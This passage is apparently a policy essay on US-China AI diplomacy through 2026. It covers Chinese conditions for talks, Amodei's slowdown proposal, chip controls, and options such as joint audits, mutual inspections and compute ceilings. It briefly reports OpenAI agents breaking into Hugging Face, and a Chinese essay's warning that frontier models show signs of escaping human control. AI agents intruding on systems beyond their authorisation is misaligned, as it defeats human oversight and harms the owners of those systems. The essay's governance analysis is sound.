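The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both called them constructive. The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its officials had taken a stern position on American restrictions, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. These statements support McGuire's point that the Chinese side wanted to talk about chip controls, but they don't show whether Hass is right about poor preparation.

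Beijing got no relief from the controls, but that November Xi and President Biden still agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. China was therefore willing to accept a rule while its main complaint was unresolved, at least when the rule didn't require it to give up anything it wanted.

AI Safety in China records no further formal talks on AI risk until Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no agenda. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and might begin in four to eight weeks.

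Bessent's agenda would affect the two countries unequally, because the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which a terrorist could download, while the leading American ones mostly do not. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers reply that open weights also help defenders, because security teams can inspect and modify them. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had preferred a broader theme, speaking of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

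The scholars who wrote that week wanted cooperation on limited terms. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the agreement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed red lines, since he thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic. Cai listed three subjects for joint work: cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, and protection of critical infrastructure. But she wrote that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into review or compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone.

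On the second day of the summit, Anthropic published a policy paper urging Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the timing inexplicable. Although Anthropic is a private company and does not speak for the American government, Chinese commentators came to treat it over the following months as the main author of the rules they expected Washington to propose.

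In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for constant improvement in the measures that prevent loss of control over AI, and for a governance framework based on consensus. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives the passage. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?* (2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong Yan accepted that loss of control was a real risk and blamed the incident on America's reliance on the market and its neglect of safety. Zhong also criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation. Zhong argued for developing AI while governing it faster, and ruled out refusing to develop it.

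### The conditions of 30 August

China's fullest response to the idea of controlling frontier models is *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), or "Anthropic has caught the American disease". It appeared on 30 August, less than four weeks before Xi was due in Washington, on Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Officials often use the account to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

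Much of the post attacks Anthropic. The writer alleges that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, sends data back to the company without users' consent, and complains that a mode that lets the tool approve its own actions became the default in August. The writer then argues that the American government let this happen. An executive order on frontier AI had at first given officials 90 days to examine new models before release, but the final version cut this to 30 and made the review voluntary. The company had meanwhile spent heavily on lobbying, and so was helping to write the rules that would bind it.

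The post therefore sets two conditions for substantive talks between the two governments. First, they must jointly distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. The writer fears that if an American company makes that distinction, its competitors will always be classed as unsafe. Second, the United States must show that the rules bind its own companies. The post says the United States should investigate American developers, make them publish how their systems identify users, and have them accept third-party audits before it asks China to limit the release of models or disclose their risks.

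The writer accepts some limits and says the question is now who decides which frontier models are dangerous, no longer whether to control them. In the writer's view, the two sides could jointly test and restrict any capability likely to do serious harm, but should leave ordinary research and commercial use alone. The writer also describes American proposals as an attempt to make China "accept an order partly defined by American companies", in Bloomberg's translation. Organski's latecomers had the same grievance, but about rules written by governments.

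Neither condition mentions chips. The post criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an older essay in which he wanted democracies to restrict China's chip supply, but it does not ask for more chips in return for talks. It asks for a say in defining which models are dangerous and for proof that the definition applies to everyone. These demands concern standing more than benefits. They also have a practical use, since whoever defines a dangerous model can decide whether cheap Chinese models may be sold abroad.

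Concrete worries also lay behind the rhetoric. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos model as a weapon against them, and wanted to know why the company refused them access to it for normal purposes. In July they were still asking Washington what the dialogue would cover, partly to decide whom to send. If Hass is right about why the Geneva talks went wrong, that was a sensible question.

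### A call to slow down, with chip controls attached

On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). He also wanted action against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. He thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), an article in the Chinese state tabloid Global Times that cites Reuters.

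Combining the two proposals made sense from Amodei's point of view, because the lead would give American companies time to be careful. For a Chinese reader, it meant a slowdown whose pace depended on China staying second. In a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser made the related objection that a government Amodei had called authoritarian and a grave danger could hardly be expected to negotiate.

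China's foreign ministry answered on 14 September, when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. He neither accepted nor rejected the idea of slowing down. The commerce ministry's charge of "technological hegemony" was harsher. The day before Guo spoke, a senior security official had published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to obstruct innovation elsewhere.

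Global Times had academics and industry analysts respond to the proposal itself. Xin Qiang, a US expert at Fudan University, told Chen Qingrui that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. Two days later, telecoms analyst Ma Jihua went further in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Ma thought American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept going, and that the slogan would never become policy. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called it a face-saving excuse for firms whose enormous investments had not yet produced an overwhelming lead.

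Xin's worry is reasonable, since Amodei described preserving an advantage as part of the plan. The claim in Qi's headline, that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse are on the same side, is much weaker. On the day Guo spoke, Trump called the campaign for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. It would be strange for him to fear this if a slowdown were a scheme to hold China back.

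Irene Zhang, who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, attributes such misreadings to analysts in Beijing usually looking for Americans' motives in company finances and opinion polls (*How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). They find it hard to believe how strongly some Americans care about liberal democracy or fear the danger of AI. When Zhang described Amodei's reasoning to a well-informed Chinese attendee at a research conference in Seoul, he was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Americans who propose a pause out of real fear may therefore have to persuade people who assume that the fear is marketing.

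At the end of the month, Xie Hui (2026), of the China Institute of International Studies, made a more careful version of the Chinese complaint in *中国AI威胁论* ("The China AI threat theory"). Xie asks whether a technology's danger should be judged by how a country uses it or by which country holds it. One example is a Reuters article about Chinese humanoid robots and war. Reuters also mentioned American army research into militarised humanoids, and found no evidence that China had deployed armed ones. Xie argues that if military AI is risky, every state should be held to the same standard of risk, because otherwise whichever country is catching up fastest is treated as the threat.

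Xie's argument about standards is fair, but it leaves out a reason for treating states differently. A government may reasonably worry more about a weapon in a rival's hands than about the same weapon in its own, and Chinese officials' fear of Mythos suggests that China does too. A common standard would not remove this worry and could only stop either side from presenting it as a neutral technical finding.

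### What the two presidents agreed

Xi and Trump met in Washington on 23–25 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which was to meet by November, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Nobody explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or how much each side would have to reveal. "Super intelligence" was Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" the change (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*).

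China's version of the agreement put relations between the two countries first. According to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, the presidents agreed to draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, to use the dialogue, and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Neither version limits either country's models.

Trump settled that point the next day, when he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to global warming, which he considers a hoax, and said he would rather not combine efforts with China while America was ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had already said that America would lose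 its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In September 2026 the plainest refusals came from the dominant state, whose leaders gave their country's lead as the reason, whereas power transition theorists usually look for reluctance in the rising state.

Bessent spoke more warmly about the dialogue in an early November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, saying the two countries could show how to combine competition with responsible leadership (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

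Qing Yuan's essay in Qiushi followed on 16 November, three days before the presidents met again. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), considers it the strongest warning about AI that such an authoritative Chinese publication had yet printed. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, it might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival.

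In the rest of the essay, Qing Yuan blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for repeated export controls and for bypassing the United Nations to form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan argues that this has destroyed so much trust that the great powers can make little progress on military AI or joint risk assessment. The essay calls for safety red lines, but also room for industry to experiment and a right for each state to choose its own way of regulating, and it does not suggest slowing anything down. Since full agreement is unlikely soon, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

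These first steps are small compared with the danger the essay describes. Qing Yuan may not take the danger very seriously, or may think that China and the United States trust each other too little to start anywhere else. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may also see the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (jacquesthibs; AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's official account added little to this and focused on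 a relationship of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", for which the two sides would draw up an action plan (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

On 27 November Qiushi's website published an abridged version of Qing Yuan's essay. It kept the warning about human survival and the passage on inequality between countries but dropped the attack on export controls. Editors shorten articles for many reasons, but they were at least willing to print the warning twice, the second time without the attack.

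### Scientists, companies and one engineer

Some prominent Chinese scientists are far more worried than the official statements suggest. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and he signed that year's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead China's AI safety institute. Officials have occasionally used similar language. Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, said in 2023 that humanity must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments.

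These examples come from the memo by MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt and was collecting encouraging statements. The memo is good evidence that a Chinese official can discuss loss of control without embarrassment, but weaker evidence of willingness to stop. Its only call for a pause comes from a scientist, and a stop button can be kept ready while development continues.

Chinese companies are moving the other way. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to train itself completely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese developers have come to believe in human-level AI but do not yet take seriously AI far beyond that level. If he is right, they would see less danger in racing than American developers do, which would make d in the pause inequality smaller for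 China. The Chinese government may take the prospect more seriously than the companies do. Version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, issued in September, warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, Thorbecke reports.

In a blog post of 13 September, which Zhang translated, the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run fast, and he expects AI to match him within a year, which gives him no pleasure. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same systems without him.

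Liu distrusts the people proposing a mutual pause, though he might seem an ideal supporter of one. He thinks Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, and he works at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. Readers of the blog mostly agreed with him, and a state-owned business newspaper covered the post sympathetically. Zhang finds it worrying that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to conclude that only hostility to China motivates those researchers.

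For Liu, an American-led pause would protect the monopoly he fears. He might see it quite differently if it also opened American methods to everyone, as Plan A proposes, or if it dropped the restriction on publishing weights.

### Three readings of the Chinese replies

Chinese leaders may sincerely resent rules that the United States writes, and be ready to accept limits they helped write. They may be willing to accept limits in return for enough concessions, and be complaining to get more. Or they may intend to refuse every serious limit until China has caught up, and be setting reasonable-sounding conditions while they wait. They could give the same speech in all three cases, so it is more useful to ask how China would respond to particular changes.

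| Change | Sincere grievance | Bargaining position | Rejection while behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US audits its own companies and draws the line jointly with China, but keeps its chip controls | China begins serious talks | China accepts this and asks for chips next | China finds a new objection |
| The US relaxes chip controls but writes the rules alone | China still objects to the rules | China moderates its objections | China takes the chips and refuses the limit |
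| China catches up, with its conditions still unmet | China still refuses | China asks for more | China becomes willing to accept a limit |

None of these changes has happened in full, so the readings have to be judged on less direct evidence. The complaint about who defines danger has been steady. Cai made it in May, Yuyuan Tantian in August, Xin and Xie in September, and Qing Yuan made a version of it in November. This consistency would fit a sincere grievance, but writers in Chinese state media also repeat the same line when officials want them to, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere. Liu is a better source because he was writing on his own blog for Chinese readers and was not trying to persuade Washington. Even he had to consider the censors, as he mentioned, and he disliked Anthropic and OpenAI more than the American government.

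The timing favours reading the conditions as a bargaining position rather than a sincere grievance. Yuyuan Tantian set conditions for substantive discussions shortly before a summit, and Xi then agreed to a dialogue although the United States had not carried out any audits. Tensions also eased whenever the presidents met. Someone who thinks the grievance is sincere could reply that the conditions still stand, because an incident channel and a promise to talk are not very substantive. That is true so far, but the reply would fail if China signed an agreement on testing models with the conditions still unmet.

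Neither of the two conditions concerns chips, which suggests that China was not seeking a purely material bargain. Chips are what Chinese companies lack most, so a negotiator who wanted to trade a grievance for something useful would presumably have asked for them. Beijing may have been saving that demand for the talks themselves, as it had in 2024. But the omission also fits Larson and Shevchenko's account of a state that wants admission on equal terms.

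Chinese officials' own proposals are the evidence that China rejects a slowdown outright. Their plans cover misuse, incidents, military decisions and help for poorer countries, and none would slow the training of a Chinese model. Zhong Yan and Qing Yuan describe alarming dangers and then recommend more development with better rules. Yuyuan Tantian's first condition could also serve as a permanent veto, since either side can refuse to agree on a line for as long as it wants. The second condition doesn't have this flaw, because whether an outside auditor has examined an American company is a matter of fact.

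If China were only waiting to catch up, its interest in limits should grow as its gap with the United States shrinks. Its language about losing control of AI did become stronger between 2024 and late 2026, while its models drew closer to American ones. But the July incidents, which happened in the same period, could also explain the change, since they would have alarmed Chinese leaders whatever the gap. The nuclear cases offer some support for the catch-up explanation, because China has more often refused limits while its own forces were small.

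On balance, the objection to American authorship looks real, and Chinese officials have also used it as a bargaining tool. A government could easily have both motives, and neither would make a pause impossible. The third reading, that China's leaders privately oppose every limit, is harder to dismiss than their safety speeches might suggest. No American government has offered China a serious mutual limit, so leaders who held that view would not yet have had to admit it. Amodei's proposal came from a company and was meant to keep China behind, while Trump has ruled out slowing down at all.

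## What the dominant power would have to offer, and at what cost

An American government that wanted China to accept a mutual limit would have to decide what to give in return. Political scientists call such concessions accommodation. T. V. Paul argues in *Accommodating Rising Powers* that accommodation takes more than keeping the peace, since unequal powers can be at peace without any change in their standing. The dominant power must also treat the rising one as a legitimate stakeholder and concede it some status. Paul (2018) lists several kinds of accommodation, including agreement on the norms of the international order, agreement on territory, a place in the world economy, and a voice in international institutions. An AI pause would mostly involve the economic and institutional kinds, which carry very different risks because China could use imported chips to train models, while aseat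 on a committee would give it no computing power.

### How Britain gave way

Britain's treatment of the United States between 1895 and 1903 is the usual example of successful accommodation. The two countries clashed over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, a canal across Central America, and the boundary of Alaska. Campbell writes in *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* that the United States won a complete diplomatic victory in each dispute, and that the British felt little resentment.

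Britain gave up very different amounts in the three concessions. In 1895 President Cleveland insisted that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed. By agreeing, it conceded that the United States had a right to intervene in the affairs of the western hemisphere, but it lost very little territory, because the arbitrators awarded it about nine tenths of the disputed land. The canal was a bigger concession. In the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of 1901, Britain gave up the protection of an 1850 treaty that had barred either country from controlling a canal alone. The United States could then build a canal that let its fleet move quickly between two oceans. In the Alaska dispute, the loss fell on Canada. The British judge on the 1903 boundary tribunal sided with the three American members against the two Canadians, and many Canadians were furious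 with Britain.

These concessions may not have produced the friendship that followed. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere* (1996), a thesis on the same years, argues that Britain had no choice because it was overextended and weaker than the United States in the region. If so, the Americans got only what they could have taken. But how Britain yielded may also have mattered. According to History Today's *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain*, Roosevelt still remembered as president how cordial Britain had been during the Spanish–American War of 1898, when much of Europe was hostile.

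The United States is under much less pressure in AI than Britain was in the Caribbean. It leads, so any concession would give up something it could keep for some time. That makes concessions harder to defend in Washington, but it should also make them more convincing to Beijing.

### A shared definition, applied at home

Washington could begin with the first of the conditions China set in August 2026, a joint definition of the dangers that the rules cover. Officials and scientists from both countries would list dangerous capabilities, such as hacking a power grid without human help, and agree on a test for each. The two countries could still compete as usual on anything not listed. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition that the two governments could widen later. It also proposes that the talks open with an American technical briefing on how OpenAI's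 agents broke into Hugging Face, at which the Chinese side could ask questions.

China would gain a share in writing the rules and some protection against Americans calling its models unsafe when their real objection is the low price. The United States would lose the freedom to decide alone what is banned. If a new technique alarmed only American scientists, it would stay legal until China agreed to ban it, and the delay could be dangerous. The agreement could reduce this danger by letting either government suspend a new technique everywhere for, say, ninety days while experts examined it.

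China's other condition was proof that the rules bind American companies. The same auditors could run the same tests on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and publish the results. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of this condition. An Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, and state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI. In 2026 Washington treated American models more strictly than Chinese ones. It forced Anthropic to take two models off the market for several weeks, while its voluntary framework for testing new models exempts Chinese models with published weights. But the government keeps that framework secret, which gives Beijing little reason to trust it, and publishing it would be an easy first step.

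Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains why audits might reassure China when friendly words do not. A reassuring gesture has to give up enough that a government planning to exploit its rival would refuse to make it, but not so much that a sincere government would be in serious danger if the rival took advantage. In one of Kydd's examples, Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, and he asked for nothing in return.

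Audits do well by this standard because an American government that wanted a pause only to hold China back would hate to let outsiders delay its own leading companies. By contrast, a government might agree to an emergency telephone line whatever its intentions. Audits would slow American companies and expose them to leaks, but they would not give China any chips. However, a later president could cancel the audits unless Congress had made them law.

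### Inspectors in both countries

Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Testing a rival's models is harder. A secure area inside a chip that runs only code approved by both governments would let each side test the other's model without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government. In September 2026, Leicht and Singer still called the science of verification "nascent" in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

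Inspections that expose both sides equally are also hard to define. Suppose America has a hundred large data centres and China has twenty. If each side makes twenty visits a year, American inspectors can see every Chinese site while Chinese inspectors see only a fifth of the American ones. If each side visits a fifth of the other's sites, China makes twenty visits and America makes four. Either rule looks fair to one government and unfair to the other. A better standard would give each side an equal chance of discovering a violation of the same size, though negotiators would have trouble explaining it to the public.

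Mutual inspection would give China information about secret American projects, and also the right to inspect the dominant power, which few states have ever had. The United States could expel the inspectors in a day, but they would still know any training methods they had seen.

### Ten units against two

The limit itself may matter more to China than any arrangement around it. Suppose the United States has ten units of computing power and China has two. This understates the American advantage, which AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts at roughly ten to one. Suppose also that a forbidden training run takes 60 unit-months, so the United States could finish it in six months.

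The two governments could freeze computing power at present levels, set a common ceiling of ten units and let China build up to it, or limit each country to five units for training models. Under the third plan, America would use its remaining five units only to run finished models, and the two countries would split the output equally.

| | Freeze at present levels | Common ceiling of ten | Ceiling of five, with shared benefits |
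|---|---|---|---|
| American units for training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Chinese units for training | 2 | 2, rising to 10 | 2, rising to 5 |
| All the computing power America can use on the first day | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| All the computing power China can use on the first day | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Time America needs for a breakout | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time China needs for a breakout | 30 months | 30 months, falling to 6 | 30 months, falling to 12 |

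The freeze suits the United States, which keeps its lead and could break out five times as fast as China. China would object that the agreement fixed its inferiority as a ratio, as the naval treaties did Japan's. The freeze is also a poor safeguard. If discovering a secret run and responding to it takes eight months, China would be caught long before it finished, but the United States would not.

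A common ceiling of ten gives China an equal right to build. If it could double its computing power every year, it would catch up in about 28 months. Either country could then break out in six months, faster than the other could respond, so the rule that looks fairest would be the least stable. American officials would object that they had given up their lead without becoming safer. They might prefer to accept the ceiling and keep their export controls, so that China had an equal right to build but far fewer chips. British ministers suggested something similar to Japan in 1934, and Japan turned it down.

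With a ceiling of five, China could reach the limit in about 16 months, and each country would then need a year to break out. That leaves four months to spare for the response. China's usable computing power would more than double on the first day, while America's would fall by a quarter. In the pause inequality, sharing raises China's share inside the pause, and the low ceiling limits what either side could do with its machines if it left.

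American companies would object most, since they paid for the five units they could no longer use for training. China might object to relying on services that America could switch off. It would also want proof that America could not return the spare machines to training, which would restore America's ten units and six-month breakout. Limiting data flow between groups of chips would help, as would placing the machines in a third country, as Plan A does with new data centres.

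All of these figures change over time. If training kept getting three times more efficient each year, a breakout that initially took twelve months would take only four a year later. The agreement would have to keep lowering even a ceiling of five, or restrict research on training methods too.

### Relief from chip controls

China could reach a ceiling of five or ten much sooner if Washington relaxed its export controls. The Japan Times (2025) called this one of China's biggest requests of American officials. A paper from Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), calls chips the most easily checked test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. Many American officials have refused to consider relaxing the controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls "should not be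 up for negotiation".

The Trump administration has repeatedly negotiated over chip export controls. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Rhodium Group saw the reversal as an implicit admission that China's control over critical minerals gave it leverage. That December, Trump permitted sales of the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. In September, Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that the licensed chips were still not shipping.

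The conditions help explain why. The American rules required every chip to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials fear tampering. Fudan's paper adds that if China accepted the tests and the 25% charge on revenue, it could appear to recognise Washington's authority over the supply chain. Trump said the reason was that China wanted to develop its own chips. Both accounts are plausible, and Fudan's suggests that a materially valuable concession can still fail if its terms lower the recipient's standing. The H200 offer was also a weak signal in Kydd's sense, because a government that collects a quarter of the revenue may be allowing the sales for the money.

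Critics also fear that chips will strengthen a rival. FDD expects the H200 sales to help China's armed forces, and IFP warned that selling another Nvidia chip, the B30A, would erode America's main advantage, computing power. This objection draws on the memory of the 1930s. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had said it was his last territorial demand in Europe, but six months later his army occupied Prague. The Sudetenland contained the fortifications Czechoslovakia needed to defend itself. Germany then took over the Czech arms industry and used Czech-built tanks in its invasion of France in 1940.

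Appeasement failed mainly because no offer would have satisfied Hitler. But Britain and France also chose a concession that made Germany stronger and that they could reverse only by going to war. They had been slower to grant standing to the democratic governments before him. The major powers recognised Germany's equal right to armaments, in principle, only in December 1932, seven weeks before Hitler took office. So the usual warning against concessions concerns both what the rival wants and what kind of concession it receives. Nobody can be sure what China wants, so the United States has good reason to be careful about what kind of concession it offers.

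Chips are a less dangerous concession than fortifications, because Washington can stop future shipments and chips already delivered lose much of their value within a few years. Washington could also sell chips that run finished models but are of little use for training. These would help Chinese companies serve their customers without bringing a breakout much closer. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies that governments would need to develop early.

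To guard against further demands, Washington could tie each chip shipment to a specific Chinese commitment, such as opening a data centre to inspectors. That would limit the loss from a mistake, though it would not satisfy anyone who thinks China should get no chips.

China has the opposite worry, that America will take the relief back. The Commerce Department's November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Overseas data centres have 90 days to obtain licences for large rentals to Chinese firms. IFP had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Trump said that in the dispute over these measures, one agency wanted to be friendly with China and another wanted "a blowup". China therefore has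 to worry that the current American government, as well as the next one, could reverse course.

Beijing answered by keeping a way to retaliate. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment. An agreement could use this mutual dependence by exchanging chips for minerals in regular instalments. Each side would then lose something valuable as soon as it stopped delivering, whoever was president.

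### Sharing what AI produces

China could benefit from American AI without owning more American chips. A pause agreement could give Chinese hospitals, factories and universities access to the best permitted models at the price Americans pay. Plan A goes further and would make the models available to everyone in the world. Other countries that followed the rules would also receive data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth AI produced.

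Such access may be worth more to Beijing than many Americans assume. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. If he is right, China could get much of what it wants from a pause that limited the most advanced models but spread the use of existing ones.

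Most of the burden would fall on American companies, which would face pressure to lower prices and give Chinese developers more opportunity to copy their models' answers. Washington could end the access overnight, so it is a safe concession, but a Chinese hospital would be unwise to depend on it. The arrangement could also hurt China's standing if it looked like aid. An exchange would look better, and China has plenty to offer in return, since it leads in batteries and industrial robots.

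Sharing matters more the longer a pause lasts. In a hypothetical case from *Introducing Plan A*, AI helps America's economy grow by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. If they began at the same size, America's would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. Two countries could obey the same ceiling throughout and still end up far apart in national power, which is the subject of Organski's theory.

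### Who would be in charge

The United States could treat China as an equal in the body that runs a pause by sharing the chair with it, recruiting half the staff from each country, and requiring both governments to approve any change to the ceiling. This would give China visible equality with the United States without moving any computing power. The main drawback is deadlock, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses doubt that either country would let a third country cast the deciding vote.

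One answer is to agree in advance that the ceiling stays where it is whenever the two countries disagree. This rule is cautious, and it favours neither country if both have reached a common ceiling. But if the freeze held the United States at ten units and China at two, every deadlock would preserve the American lead. Joint leadership would therefore be worth much less to China if the limits were unequal.

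*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in who holds power in an institution from changes in how it works. China would transform the International Monetary Fund if it took over the leadership and had the Fund lend without conditions, but not if it only gained a few more votes. The equivalent transformation in an AI body would be Chinese control over which tests a model must pass. The United States could share the chair with China without allowing that, as long as neither side could rewrite the tests alone.

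US allies would be uneasy about any arrangement between the two strongest powers. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that let Germany exceed the limits in the Treaty of Versailles and build a navy up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's. Britain did not consult France, and the French were alarmed. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. An AI body run by Washington and Beijing would make decisions about Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment and about data centres in many other countries. The Center for American Progress therefore wants the United States to consult its allies before it agrees to any joint system of testing and restrictions. The United States could also offer them seats, but China's equality with the United States would look less impressive in a body with thirty members.

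Some scholars would offer China much more than a seat. In a 2015 article, *A U.S.–China Grand Bargain?*, Charles Glaser proposed that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would settle its disputes in the South and East China Seas peacefully and accept a lasting American military role in East Asia. Glaser thought China's agreement to these terms would be evidence that its aims were limited, since a state that wanted to dominate the region would be reluctant to accept them. *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder bargain, in which the United States would accept China's continued growth and China would reassure the United States that it could be content without global pre-eminence.

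Glaser's bargain would address a much deeper grievance than any in AI policy, but it would be a bad way to secure a pause. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips. If China gained control of the island and the factories survived, computing power could shift further toward China than under any export licence. If the factories were destroyed, the whole world would lose their chips. The United States could not take the concession back, and Japan and South Korea would wonder whether Washington would defend them. The milder bargain avoids these dangers, though general assurances about growth and pre-eminence would be hard to verify.

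### A fixed term and an agreed way out

A rising power will find a limit easier to accept if it knows when the limit ends. The agreement could run for three years, for example, and then lapse unless both governments renewed it. China would accept a lower position only temporarily, and it could seek better terms once it was stronger. The United States would lose the chance to lock in its lead, and both countries would risk the pause expiring before AI was safe.

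Finke examined eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set out criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly set out how an unhappy member may leave. For AI, Finke suggests raising the limit on computing power in steps as conditions are met. A good condition would track the danger and leave little room for argument, but it is hard to do both. Governments can dispute the judgement of an expert council. A fixed date would avoid such disputes, but it is no evidence of safety, and companies would stockpile chips and data beforehand so that they could race ahead when the date arrived. Governments would therefore need to limit those preparations too.

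A fixed term is more useful because a new American president can abandon a predecessor's agreement. The United States joined the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018, under a different president. A treaty would need two thirds of the Senate, which would be hard to win, and it still might not bind a successor. President George W. Bush left the missile defence treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. Congress could protect some terms, including the audits and any relief on chips, by writing them into law, but it could not force a president to cooperate with China. A three-year agreement that fell within one presidency would not depend on a successor's support, though it would be too short for Plan A.

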